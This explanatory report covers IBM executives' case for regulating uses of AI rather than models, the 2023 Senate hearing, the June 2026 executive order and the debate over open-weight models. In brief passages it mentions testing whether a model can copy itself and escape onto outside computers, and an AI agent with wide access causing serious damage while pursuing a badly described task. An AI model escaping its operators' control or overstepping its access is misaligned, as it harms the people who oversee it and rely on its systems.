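# IBM's leaders on AI governance: Arvind Krishna, Rob Thomas, Christina Montgomery and watsonx

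## IBM's leaders, its AI business and its proposal to regulate uses

IBM is an American technology company that sells software, consulting and large computers to businesses and governments. Since 2020 its leaders have asked governments to regulate particular uses of artificial intelligence rather than the technology itself, with stricter rules for riskier uses. IBM calls this precision regulation. The company sells AI and software that other organisations use to govern their own AI, so it could gain or lose from the rules governments choose. Three executives have made its case in public: Arvind Krishna, the chief executive; Rob Thomas, who runs the software business; and Christina Montgomery, who oversaw privacy and trust until she left in 2025.

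### The three executives

Krishna has spent his whole career at IBM. According to *Arvind Krishna*, a profile by the Indian diaspora organisation Indiaspora, he joined the company's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in 1990, became chief executive in April 2020 and added the post of chairman in January 2021. He has also headed IBM Research and the cloud and AI software business. IBM's own biography, also titled *Arvind Krishna*, credits him with driving the $34 billion purchase of Red Hat, which sells open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. He was still chairman, president and chief executive when IBM published its results on 21 October 2026.

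Thomas, who also argues about AI policy, rose through IBM's commercial side and is responsible for selling its products. According to Fortune's *Rob Thomas*, he has worked at IBM for more than 20 years in consulting, microelectronics and software, including several years in Tokyo. Krishna promoted him to chief commercial officer in January 2023, according to Channel Futures' *IBM Makes Key Executive Changes, Taps Rob Thomas as Chief Commercial Officer* (2023). A profile from his old university, Vanderbilt University's *Rob Thomas*, dates from after the release of his 2025 book *AI Value Creators* and gives his title as senior vice president for software and chief commercial officer, with responsibility for IBM's revenue and profit worldwide.

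Montgomery is a lawyer who spent 30 years at IBM. As chief privacy and trust officer, she oversaw the company's AI governance and co-chaired its AI Ethics Board, which reviews uses of AI and other technology against IBM's principles. She also sat on the US Commerce Department's AI advisory committee during the Biden administration. General Motors hired her in May 2025 under the same title. Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025) reports that an IBM spokesman confirmed her departure but would not discuss any plans to replace her. Although she no longer speaks for IBM, her 2023 testimony to the US Senate is still the fullest statement of the company's policy by any of the three.

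### What IBM sells, and to whom

IBM (2026) reported revenue of $17.1 billion for the third quarter of 2026: $7.8 billion from software, $5.3 billion from consulting, $3.7 billion from infrastructure such as mainframes, and a little from financing. It does not report AI as a separate segment, so the size of its AI business is hard to determine.

In its remarks on the fourth quarter of 2025, IBM put its generative AI "book of business" at more than $12.5 billion, up from the low hundreds of millions in the third quarter of 2023. The figure is a running total, not a year's revenue. More than $10.5 billion of it came from consulting, in which IBM helps clients plan and build AI systems, and much less came from software. IBM then stopped reporting the figure, on the grounds that AI is now part of everything it does.

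A later figure uses a different measure, annual recurring revenue, which is roughly what subscriptions and similar contracts bring in over a year. Millward (2026), in *IBM CEO Krishna*, reported that IBM's AI business passed $4 billion on this measure in the first quarter of 2026. IBM did not update that figure in July. In its remarks on the first quarter, IBM (2026) put the recurring revenue of its whole software business at $24.6 billion. If the two figures count the same kind of contract, AI made up about a sixth of the total. Generative AI also accounted for about 30% of the consulting backlog, the work that clients have ordered and IBM has yet to do.

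IBM sells its AI to organisations and has no mass-market chatbot. Montgomery told senators that it is "not a consumer-facing company" (Montgomery, 2023, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*). She gave supply chains, electricity grids and the detection of financial fraud as examples of how clients use its AI. Many of these clients work in fields that governments already supervise closely. Visa, NatWest and the Canadian bank RBC all feature in the remarks on early 2026. In October 2026 Krishna told analysts that Bob, IBM's AI tool for writing software, can now run on a customer's own machines, so that customers in regulated fields can keep their code and models in-house. He said on the same call that "governance matters as much as intelligence" (Kovar, 2026, *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*).

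The product at the centre of all this is watsonx, IBM's AI platform for businesses. IBM (2023) announced it on 9 May 2023, a week before Montgomery appeared at the Senate, and her written testimony mentions it, with a footnote to the press release. It had three parts:

- **watsonx.ai**, a studio in which a client's developers train, adapt and run AI models. IBM planned to release it in July 2023.
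- **watsonx.data**, a store for the data that goes into those models, also planned for July.
- **watsonx.governance**, a toolkit for documenting AI systems and for detecting bias and drift (a model's results shifting over time). IBM promised it for later that year.

The platform has since grown, and by October 2026 Krishna was describing it as including Bob and Orchestrate. Orchestrate coordinates AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

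Most of what the studio offered at launch was foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that a company can adapt to many jobs. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to input. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download and run its weights, even if the training data and code are not published. IBM trains its own family of models, called Granite, but has never relied on them alone. At launch it promised thousands of open models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. By the end of 2025, Bob was selecting from Granite, models from the French company Mistral, and Anthropic's Claude, which IBM counts among the frontier models, the most capable of their time.

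IBM makes its money largely by fitting models, its own and others', into the work of large organisations, so it has a fairly clear interest in the policy it recommends. Restrictions on models would narrow the supply of what it installs, while rules on uses would leave that supply alone and give clients a reason to buy governance software and advice. But those rules would also fall on IBM's own customers, because the high-risk uses are in banks, insurers, hospitals and employers. IBM's proposal is therefore probably not just an attempt to keep regulation away from its market.

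### Regulating a model and regulating its use

A rule on a model takes effect when somebody builds or releases it, however it is later used. A government might require a test before release, or a licence to train models above a certain size. A rule on a use (or "use case", as the industry calls it) takes effect when somebody puts a system to a particular purpose, such as screening loan applications, whichever model the system contains. Montgomery illustrated this with a wrench, which people use both to assemble desks and to build aeroplanes. The rules for desks and aeroplanes depend mainly on what each is for, and hardly at all on the wrench.

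IBM set out its proposal in 2020 in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who directed its policy group. IBM based the proposal on three principles. Companies should be held accountable in proportion to the risk of the application and their role in it. People should be able to find out where and how AI is being used and why it reached a given result. Companies should test systems for bias before and after deploying them.

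A company can be a provider, an owner or both. Providers contribute research, tools and programming interfaces, while owners train, manage, operate or control the models in commercial use. The distinction is based on the principle that a duty should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

Five duties follow, heavier or lighter according to risk:

1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official, who answers for internal guidance and compliance.
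2. Assess every system's potential for harm. For high-risk uses, go on to a detailed assessment, in a form that an auditor can check, and keep the records for a minimum period.
3. Disclose the AI's purpose to consumers and businesses. This does not extend to source code or trade secrets, and harmless applications may need no disclosure at all.
4. Explain how a system reached a conclusion that matters to someone's life, which means keeping audit trails for input and training data.
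5. Test for bias, fairness, robustness and security, before sale or deployment and after.

The paper's proposals are less strict than its headings suggest. Precision regulation, as proposed in 2020, was in good part a plan for supervised self-regulation. On testing, Hagemann and Leclerc wanted to avoid "potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements" and to rely on agreed definitions, best practices and global standards. Governments would convene the bodies that write the standards, help to pay for places to test systems, and reward companies that volunteered to comply. One suggested reward was a liability safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to firms that certify to recognised standards.

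### What changed in 2023

Montgomery's testimony of 16 May 2023 was firmer than the 2020 paper, and she wanted Congress to adopt four elements. The first, different rules for different risks, was almost unchanged from 2020. The second, clearly defined risks, was new. It called for clear guidance on which uses are inherently high-risk, whereas the 2020 paper had left each company to make the initial assessment itself. The third, transparency, now meant that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can reach a human instead. The fourth would require companies to carry out impact assessments for higher-risk uses and attest that they had done so. These assessments would document how a system performs on tests for bias and how else it could affect the public.

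The ethics official appeared instead in another passage, on businesses' obligations, as something companies "must have (or be required to have)", along with an ethics board. The duty to explain individual decisions was no longer a separate element, and the safe harbour was removed.

Montgomery also said that the law should require AI developers to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they used to train it. She did not tie this requirement to any use, so it is a mild rule on the technology itself within a proposal to regulate only uses. The requirement is sensible, because a bank can measure how a model treats its applicants but cannot discover from outside what data the model was trained on. Precision regulation seems to need at least this much regulation of models to work.

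Krishna restated the policy that autumn in an article built on three tenets. Inquirer Business in the Philippines carried a version titled *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023), dated 10 October 2023; a fuller version addresses the US Congress and administration. The first tenet is to regulate the risk of AI, not its algorithms. Krishna argued that nobody has needed a licence to invent a new computer chip, and that governments could regulate AI as they do chips, by controlling when, where and how people use it. The comparison works well for invention but less well afterwards, because a seller ships a chip to a buyer, while anyone can copy an open-weight model without its developer learning where it went.

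His second tenet is that those who create AI and those who deploy it should both be accountable for harm. An employer that uses AI in hiring cannot claim immunity from a discrimination charge, and a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable too. In the American version, Krishna also warns about Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and urges Congress not to create another broad shield of that kind "irrespective of reasonable care". Three years earlier, IBM had proposed legal protection as an incentive. The two positions are compatible, because Krishna's wording leaves room for a safe harbour that companies earn by meeting standards, but IBM's emphasis had shifted from offering protection to limiting it.

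The main new idea was the third tenet, which was to support open innovation and reject licensing, under which a developer would need government permission to build or release certain models. Neither the 2020 paper nor the four elements in Montgomery's testimony had addressed it. Krishna argued that licensing would raise costs, shut out small firms and open-source developers, and entrench a few large companies. Two months later, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, an association for open AI development.

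His article leaves out nearly everything specific, including impact assessments, disclosure to consumers and a schedule of testing. Instead, it describes how watsonx provides governance at every stage of an AI system's life. A legislator drafting a bill would get far more help from Montgomery's testimony.

### One model, two uses

Montgomery's own contrast, between a chatbot that recommends restaurants and a system that supports decisions on credit, shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose that one developer supplies the same foundation model to a travel company, which builds the chatbot, and to a bank, whose loan officers have the model read applications and recommend an answer. Put the 2020 duties and the 2023 testimony together, and the work divides roughly like this:

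| | Restaurant chatbot | Credit decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Developer and travel company each make a brief first assessment, and can stop there | Both make the first assessment; a detailed, auditable impact assessment follows, which falls most naturally to the bank |
| Disclose | Travel company makes clear that the user is talking to a machine; developer discloses the model's training data and performance | Bank tells applicants that AI is involved and explains the result; developer makes the same disclosure as for the chatbot |
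| Test | Light checks, in proportion to the risk | Developer and bank both test for bias, before sale and before deployment |
| Monitor | Little or nothing | Bank keeps monitoring the system and retests it |

The model and the developer's disclosure are the same in both columns, but almost everything else changes with the use. The bank also remains subject to the laws against discrimination in lending, just as it would if its officers had decided without the model.

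The weight can vary even within the credit column. The 2020 paper bases risk on the potential for harm, the degree of automation, and how much the person using the system relies on it. A loan officer who reads each file and sometimes overrules the model presents a smaller risk than one who approves whatever it recommends. Their job descriptions are the same, so an honest assessment has to look at what the officers actually do.

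The example works because each company knows what it is building. That is the normal case for IBM, whose clients buy AI for a stated purpose. It is much less common with a general assistant on a phone, which the same person may ask about dinner, a rash and a mortgage. IBM's framework starts from the intended use, and a general assistant has no single intended use. A company with a mass-market chatbot would probably have run into this difficulty sooner.

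### Why regulate uses

IBM's most persuasive reason for regulating uses rather than models is that harm depends on context. A wrong answer about a restaurant spoils an evening, but one about a loan can cause someone to lose a house. A rule for the model itself has to treat both uses alike, so it will be too strict for restaurant advice or too lenient for loan advice. A developer whose model has passed the official test may also feel entitled to stop worrying about either use.

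Hagemann and Leclerc argued that no single set of rules could suit every industry, and that a risk-based approach allows gradual changes to existing rules. In practice, this leaves regulation to the agencies that know each field. A banking supervisor has examined lending for years and can recognise a biased loan book, whatever produced it. A new AI agency would have to learn lending, medicine and hiring all at once. The argument is strong for credit, where the law and the examiners are in place, but weaker where no agency is responsible for the harm.

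Montgomery also argued that rules tied to uses continue to apply even as the technology develops in ways nobody foresaw. The record supports her to a fair degree. IBM published its duties for high-risk decisions in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and a bank could apply them to a 2026 model almost unchanged. But the list of high-risk uses, which she wanted the authorities to define, does go out of date. Someone has to notice each new use and add it, and until then the lightest rules apply to that use.

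## The dispute over licences, a new regulator and government review of models

Precision regulation does little to address a model that is dangerous before anyone has decided how to use it. Senators pressed IBM on that gap at the 16 May 2023 hearing, and Krishna's answers have changed since then. In 2026 he accepted a kind of government review that IBM's 2023 proposals did not provide for.

### Three positions at the Senate

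Montgomery testified beside Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising current AI. All three wanted regulation, but they disagreed about what a regulator should examine and whether the country needed a new one (rush transcript by Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

Altman wanted the government to license and test models above a threshold of capability. A new agency would issue the licences and could revoke them. Developers would have to pass set tests before deployment, for example on whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent auditors would check the results. Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold should be. Altman thought the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms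 improved. He preferred to define it by capabilities, and suggested manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create novel biological agents. He intended the scheme for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and did not think the models of 2023 needed a licence.

Marcus used the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before they go on sale, as his example. Before releasing a system to 100 million people, a company would have to make a safety case to qualified outside scientists, explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms. A "nimble monitoring agency" would then watch the product in use, with authority to recall it. Marcus accepted that existing agencies could do some of this, but he thought there were too many risks and the field moved too fast for them. He therefore favoured a cabinet-level organisation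 in the United States and an international agency.

The two proposals differ more than they seemed to at the hearing. Marcus's review depends on the scale of release, and he was content to let research continue and to let companies try products on a million or even ten million people. Altman's licence would also cover development, so a developer that trained a very capable model but did not release it would need the licence but could avoid Marcus's review.

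Montgomery wanted existing agencies to regulate AI at the point where it comes into contact with society. Senator Lindsey Graham objected that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission. He asked whether there should be an agency for AI technology, and she answered "I don't think so". When he asked whether a company should need a licence to produce an AI tool, she said "some of them potentially, yes", and returned to the need to define risks.

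That answer does not fit IBM's policy, because Graham had asked about producing a tool, not using one. Montgomery probably had high-risk uses in mind, given what she said next, and Graham kept interrupting her. Neither her later article on the subject nor Krishna's repeated the concession, and by the autumn Krishna had rejected licensing outright.

Other senators found weaknesses that Graham had missed. Christopher Coons objected that existing regulators are short of resources and lack many of the legal powers they would need. Montgomery seems to have agreed, since the transcript has a stray "absolutely" in the middle of his sentence. Mazie Hirono observed that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and asked how a rule based on uses would distinguish between them. She was running out of time and did not wait for a reply. Cory Booker, whose parents both worked for IBM,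 noted that several federal agencies are dedicated to cars and asked whether Montgomery could imagine ever needing a specialised AI agency. "Oh, absolutely," she said, though she went on to describe a Congress with the skills to regulate uses and understand emerging risks. In her spoken testimony, she therefore opposed a new agency for the time being, but not necessarily for good.

### "Every agency an AI agency"

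The following week Montgomery took a harder line in an article for The Hill, *Why a single AI regulator just won't work* (2023). She argued that a new AI agency would not understand railways as the Federal Railroad Administration does. It would take years to set up, and would then have the same tight budgets and overlapping duties as every other agency. She wanted Congress to concentrate instead on "making every agency an AI agency". The road safety regulator, for instance, would handle self-driving cars. Agencies would get money to hire experts and would work with businesses and universities.

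She also proposed an AI Center of Competence, based in either the White House science office or the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing and property. It would advise other agencies and keep their knowledge current, but would not regulate anyone. Finally, she proposed a national privacy or AI law. Under it, a company could not let an AI system influence a consequential decision about a person unless it disclosed the system's use and gave basic information on how the model works, how its developer trained it and how it performs in tests for bias.

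This answers about half of Coons's objection. Money and advice would help an agency that does not understand the technology, but not one that lacks the authority to act. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had raised a related problem with creating new agencies. Congress could create ten, he said, but companies would still "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked scientific expertise. If experts are scarce, there is a good case for putting many of them in one place, which both Montgomery's centre and the agency she opposed would do.

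On 5 June she sent the senators written answers, which added several demands. In Montgomery (2023), *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, IBM asked for federal preemption, meaning that a national law would override state laws on similar concerns. It wanted expert agencies to enforce the rules, and opposed a private right of action, which would let individuals sue under the new law. It also saw no need for a new liability framework, because judges could work through most questions under existing common law, but she asked for a way to identify harms that no current regulator can remedy.

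IBM's position on lawsuits was a surprise after what Montgomery had said at the hearing. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed that Congress simply create a federal right for people harmed by AI to sue. Blumenthal remarked that the duty of care Montgomery favoured seemed to fit this idea. "No, that's exactly right," she replied, adding that a company which discriminates cannot use AI as a shield. IBM accepted lawsuits under existing law and opposed only a new right to sue, so the two statements can be reconciled, although Hawley had proposed a new right.

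Krishna emphasised liability more that October. In an interview with POLITICO, *IBM CEO* (2023), he repeated that developers and deployers should both be accountable for harm. He admitted that this would expose IBM to legal risk, though less than its rivals, because IBM builds mainly for businesses that have a financial interest in obeying the law. He did not explain how lawmakers should enforce this accountability. In a television interview reported by Jacobino, in *Why IBM's CEO says don't regulate AI technology*, he wanted developers held accountable "for what the models can do", which refers to capabilities rather than uses.

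IBM would rely on liability instead of licences. A developer that expects to pay for any damage has a reason to test its model, but does not need permission to release it. This works fairly well for a biased lending system, where the victims can find the company and the company can afford to pay. It works much less well when the damage exceeds what the developer is worth, or when a criminal uses the model to harm people. Marcus also said at the hearing that litigation can take a decade or more. Leaving new questions to the common law would make that delay worse.

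### Krishna and the state laws

In April 2025 the Daily Tribune (2025) in the Philippines was still reporting Krishna's three tenets, including the comparison to computer chips. By October 2025, when Axios interviewed him for *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, he was talking mostly about the rules he did not want. He said he was sorry that Senator Ted Cruz's attempt at a moratorium on state AI laws had failed. He said IBM wanted federal legislation, but when the reporters asked which rules the federal government should impose, he named none. He pointed to laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer finance, which he thought could already catch people who deliberately misuse AI.

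IBM had wanted a single national rule for at least two years by then. But Montgomery's written answers in 2023 listed preemption alongside disclosure requirements and impact assessments, so a federal law would have replaced the state laws it removed. Krishna was speaking in a condensed interview, and may well still favour everything on that list. Even so, regretting the loss of the moratorium is a substantive change, because it means accepting a measure that removes state laws without replacing them.

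His answer about existing law also leaves out much of what IBM used to worry about. Fraud laws deal with people who misuse AI on purpose, but a bank may not know that its model is turning down good applicants from one neighbourhood. IBM had proposed impact assessments to find such problems before they harmed anyone.

Some of the state laws at stake look rather like precision regulation. Colorado's, for example, covers algorithmic discrimination, the main harm in IBM's lending and hiring examples. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to challenge the Colorado law and that the US Department of Justice intervened in the case. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, from June 2026, that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily preempt certain state laws. Its sponsors came closer to IBM's 2023 request than Cruz had, because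 they paired preemption with a federal framework.

### The executive order of June 2026

Advances in hacking revived the question of government review of models. Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model could also work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time hackers need to prepare an attack. By May 2026 the US government was examining models from several large companies for risks to national security.

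In an interview that PYMNTS dates to 5 May, Krishna said that government reviews of AI models would serve everybody well if officials reached their judgement "within a few days or a few weeks", but he feared a "bloated bureaucracy". In the same interview, according to Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he praised banking regulators for regulating the use case and not treating AI as a different technology, a view he evidently thought compatible with government review of models.

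President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials had 60 days to set up two things:

- **A classified benchmarking process** to measure how capable AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination, in consultation with other officials.
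- **A voluntary framework** through which developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help to choose which partners get it early.

The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. An earlier draft, from May, had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry had lobbied for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. That was more or less Marcus's proposal, and both versions of the order excluded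 it.

The order combines elements of the positions Altman and Montgomery took at the 2023 hearing. Its capability threshold, which applies to a model regardless of its intended use, resembles Altman's proposal. It assigns the work to the NSA, the Treasury and other existing bodies rather than a new regulator, which is closer to what Montgomery favoured. But participation is voluntary for developers, whereas both witnesses had wanted legally binding rules.

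Krishna welcomed the executive order the same day. In Krishna (2026), *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, he linked it to IBM's campaign to secure open-source software, where the company has a large business through Red Hat. Axios' *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order* (2026) reported his remarks at a summit in New York the next day. According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*, he liked the order because it was light but still let the government "intercede" when it had some evidence that something might be too dangerous. He also doubted that it was really voluntary. CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order* quotes him as saying that it is hard to refuse a president and that federal agencies could stop buying from a company that did not follow the framework.

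The order includes neither of those powers. It lets officials examine a model but not block its release, and it sets no penalty in government purchasing for developers who do not take part. Krishna was praising a stronger measure than the one Trump had signed. The power to intervene before release, on evidence of danger, would give a government much of what Altman wanted from a licence. Krishna may only have been speaking loosely on stage. But the accounting firm EY reports that some opponents of the order fear this kind of shift towards mandatory reviews. They also worry about the risks for companies that decline to join, whereas Krishna treated the pressure on those companies as an advantage.

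IBM still opposed licences, and it had already signed a voluntary White House pledge on building safe models in 2023. The change was that its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, approved of a security agency testing a model before release, with no particular use in view. This is an exception to the rule that governments should regulate uses of a technology and leave the technology alone, and Krishna has not explained how far the exception extends.

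### IBM and the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few. When Coons asked in 2023 whether Europe was going in the right direction, Montgomery said that the Act's conception was "very consistent" with precision regulation and that the approach "makes a ton of sense". After the European Parliament voted for the Act in 2024, IBM's *AI will change the world* still described it as a law on the "use and implications" of AI.

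Krishna sounded very different in New Delhi on 16 November 2026, when he told the Indian news agency IANS that Europe is the only place that regulates so hard that innovation becomes difficult. He said the result is "no ecosystem at all" and credited India with avoiding the same mistake (*India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage*, 2026).

Montgomery was commenting on a bill, and the final Act added duties for developers of general-purpose models that apply however their customers use them. IBM could consistently approve of the original design and dislike that addition. But Krishna did not mention those duties or any other provision, so his remarks are best read as a change of emphasis. They were also exaggerated, since IBM's own coding tool uses models from Mistral, a French company. If he is actually objecting to the duties for high-risk uses, his complaint would matter more,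 because those duties are the part of the Act that most resembles IBM's own proposal.

### Does the risk begin with the use?

Montgomery's case against a new regulator depends on a claim in her article for The Hill that AI's risk to society arises where it touches people. This is clearly right for lending and hiring. The algorithms hardly differ in her comparison of credit with restaurant recommendations, which she was still using in May 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *IBM Vice President*. But models do differ in whether they can help someone design a pathogen, and that difference exists before anyone uses them.

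When asked about terrorism, bioterrorism and cyberattacks before Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, Krishna called them "a good topic to worry about", according to Armitage (2023), *IBM boss warns of dangers of AI*. Regulating how AI is used is difficult in these cases because the use is a crime. Terrorists will not carry out impact assessments, and prosecutors can act only once they have found someone to charge. Only the developer or the government could check the model beforehand.

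Theft raises the same problem more clearly. Someone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without the developer's monitoring and refusals, and there is no bank or hospital regulator to intervene. A duty to guard the weights therefore has to start once training has produced a model worth stealing. A 30-day government review does not remove the risk and adds another place from which a model could leak, which is presumably why the order attaches cybersecurity and insider-risk protections to the government's access.

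A developer can also run a powerful model entirely on its own premises, to write code or do research. AI laboratories have no sectoral regulator equivalent to the Federal Railroad Administration, though IBM could fairly reply that this is a use like any other. Altman's test for self-copying is aimed at harm that could start inside a laboratory. Krishna dismissed as "far-fetched" the idea that AI systems could conspire to attack people, but an AI agent with wide access to a company's computers could accidentally do serious damage just by pursuing a badly described task.

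The best argument for rules on models is that in these cases the developer is often the only party able to prevent the harm. A hospital can check whether a system reads scans correctly, but it cannot check whether the same model could help to make a weapon, and it would be absurd to ask every hospital to try. IBM's own 2020 principle, that a duty should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, leads to the same conclusion. A government can also regulate both models and their uses. When Ossoff asked Altman whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability or only the act of using it, Altman said both.

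IBM's best reply concerns how such rules work in practice. Thresholds go out of date, as Altman conceded when he said that a limit on computing power would have to move. A limit set too low burdens harmless models, and as algorithms improve, it will miss smaller models that have become dangerous. Licences also tend to protect the companies that already have them, and Krishna has warned of "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Marcus raised the same danger at the hearing, warning that only the big companies might be able to bear the burden. Altman, who was running one of the companies able to build the most advanced models, told Booker that there would be few such companies and that this had the benefit of leaving fewer to watch.

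These arguments are strong against a general licence to build models, but much weaker against narrower duties to test for a few named dangers, protect the weights and report the results. A small company whose model is far from posing those dangers would have little to do, and the ability to help make a pathogen is dangerous however much computing power it takes. The tests would need updating and might miss some of a model's capabilities. That is a reason to maintain them, as the June order requires for cyber capabilities, and hardly a reason to wait until someone uses the model.

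In the television interview that Jacobino reported, Krishna also warned that regulated technology "will go offshore". Rules on uses have an advantage over licences here, because they bind an American bank whether its model comes from California or China, while an American licence does not bind a foreign developer. Neither does much to stop a criminal in the United States from downloading a capable foreign model and running it on a private computer.

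## Open models: IBM's case and the case for restricting access

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back or stop a particular person from running the model. IBM's leaders still want strong open models because they worry about a few companies controlling AI. Anthropic, which sells closed models, worries more about misuse of the most capable systems. The two companies disagree mainly about what a developer should have to show before releasing weights.

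### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including the chipmakers AMD and Intel, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, NASA, CERN and many universities. Members planned to build shared safety tests and tools, develop open foundation models, widen the choice of AI chips and teach AI skills. The founding aims also included informing policymakers about "precision regulation", IBM's name for its own policy.

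Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the alliance, as ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted. All except Amazon had already joined a separate body, the Frontier Model Forum, that July.

In its policy work, the Alliance has mostly opposed state bills on frontier models. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of large models, and companies that rent out the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). The AI Alliance objected in May 2024 and later supported a veto, arguing that the bill would unduly burden open-source developers and leave startups more dependent on proprietary systems. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September.

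In June 2025 the Alliance opposed New York's RAISE Act on similar grounds. The bill would have made developers of frontier models assess and reduce the risk of misuse. The AI Alliance (2025) called this "infeasible in an open source context", because whoever deploys an open model controls how people use it. This is true, and it is also the main reason for caution about open weights. If a developer loses control at release, that is its last chance to prevent harm. The Alliance concluded that the developer should have fewer duties, but one could just as well conclude that it should have more before release.

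The AI Alliance has since grown to more than 200 collaborating organisations in 29 countries. It works through two American nonprofits, one for public benefit and one an industry association. Its chairman, Anthony Annunziata, is IBM's director of AI open innovation. In April 2026 the Alliance launched Project Tapestry, which aims to let institutions in different countries train a shared model without handing over their data. Each site trains on its own data and sends only the updated weights to the others.

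The first results, from September, are modest, and the AI Alliance reports them with unusual candor. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models this way, according to the Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026). When the sites combined their weights half as often, with the same total training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had faster hardware than the Australian site, so it finished first and gained little from the Australian site's training. The Alliance will not attempt frontier scale before summer 2027, and will do so only if it finds the computing power and money.

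### Granite and Krishna's case against concentration

IBM releases its Granite models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may run them, change them and sell products built on them without paying IBM or publishing the changes, provided they keep the legal notices. The licence also grants rights to the contributors' relevant patents. It doesn't restrict how people use the models, which is a little odd given that IBM wants governments to regulate uses of AI. The lack of restrictions probably matters little in practice, because Granite models are small. The largest in the Granite 4.0 release of October 2025 had 32 billion parameters.

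Krishna argued for openness in *IBM CEO*, a February 2025 commentary for Fortune, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek had unsettled the industry with a capable open-weight model. Citing news reports, he wrote that DeepSeek had trained the model with about 2,000 Nvidia chips and $6 million. Many people had assumed that a cutting-edge model needed more than $1 billion. He concluded that AI does not have to be huge, secret or expensive. At IBM, he wrote, models built for a particular job had cut the cost of running AI by up to 30 times.

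Krishna also argued on political grounds that a handful of companies should not control AI, especially if some of them do not share values such as privacy and transparency. He wanted a broad coalition of universities, companies and civil society to build it, and he hoped that by 2026 much of society would be building AI as well as using it.

DeepSeek was good evidence that a capable model could be open and cheap, but not that it could be small. The model behind the $6 million figure, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters. According to DeepSeek's technical report, that figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. The hope for 2026 has not come true either. Open weights have widened access to AI much more than control over how developers make it. Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who advises the Alliance on science, says on the Tapestry page that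 most of the world downloads the finished model and "almost no one shapes the process".

By late 2026 Krishna was arguing for open models mainly on price. He wrote in his second Fortune commentary, also headed *IBM CEO*, that running AI now costs more than training it. In October he said that open-weight models were about 90% as good as frontier models at 10% to 25% of the cost per token, the unit of text that a model processes (reported by the French site Developpez in *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %*). In November he forecast that open-weight models would handle 80% of all tokens within three to five years, and probably nearer three (EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026)).

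Under that forecast, closed models would still earn between half and about 70% of the revenue if open models processed 80% of tokens at a tenth to a quarter of the price. Krishna expects both kinds to survive. He also estimated that China leads in open-weight models by about six months, which fits poorly with his earlier warning about leadership passing to people with different values.

### Thomas's argument after Mythos

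In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model few human experts could match at hacking. The company gave access only to a few dozen companies and researchers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good.

Thomas replied on 9 April with a short essay. Thomas (2026), in *Open Source, After Mythos*, argued that technologies tend to pass through three stages and that the rules change along the way:

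1. **Product.** A single company controls the technology, moves fast and keeps most of the value. Closed development can work well here.
2. **Platform.** Thomas names this stage but says almost nothing about it. Presumably other companies have begun to build on the product.
3. **Infrastructure.** Other systems, institutions and markets depend on the technology. He thinks AI is reaching this stage now, and that Mythos is a sign of it.

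His case for openness at the last stage is that no developer can foresee every failure, attack and customer need, so a critical system is safer when many outsiders can inspect, challenge and improve it. He called restricting access "an understandable instinct", but held that at this scale "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment". He also argued that wider participation would make the technology more legitimate. He conceded that open source does not eliminate risk and that it needs serious governance and active maintenance.

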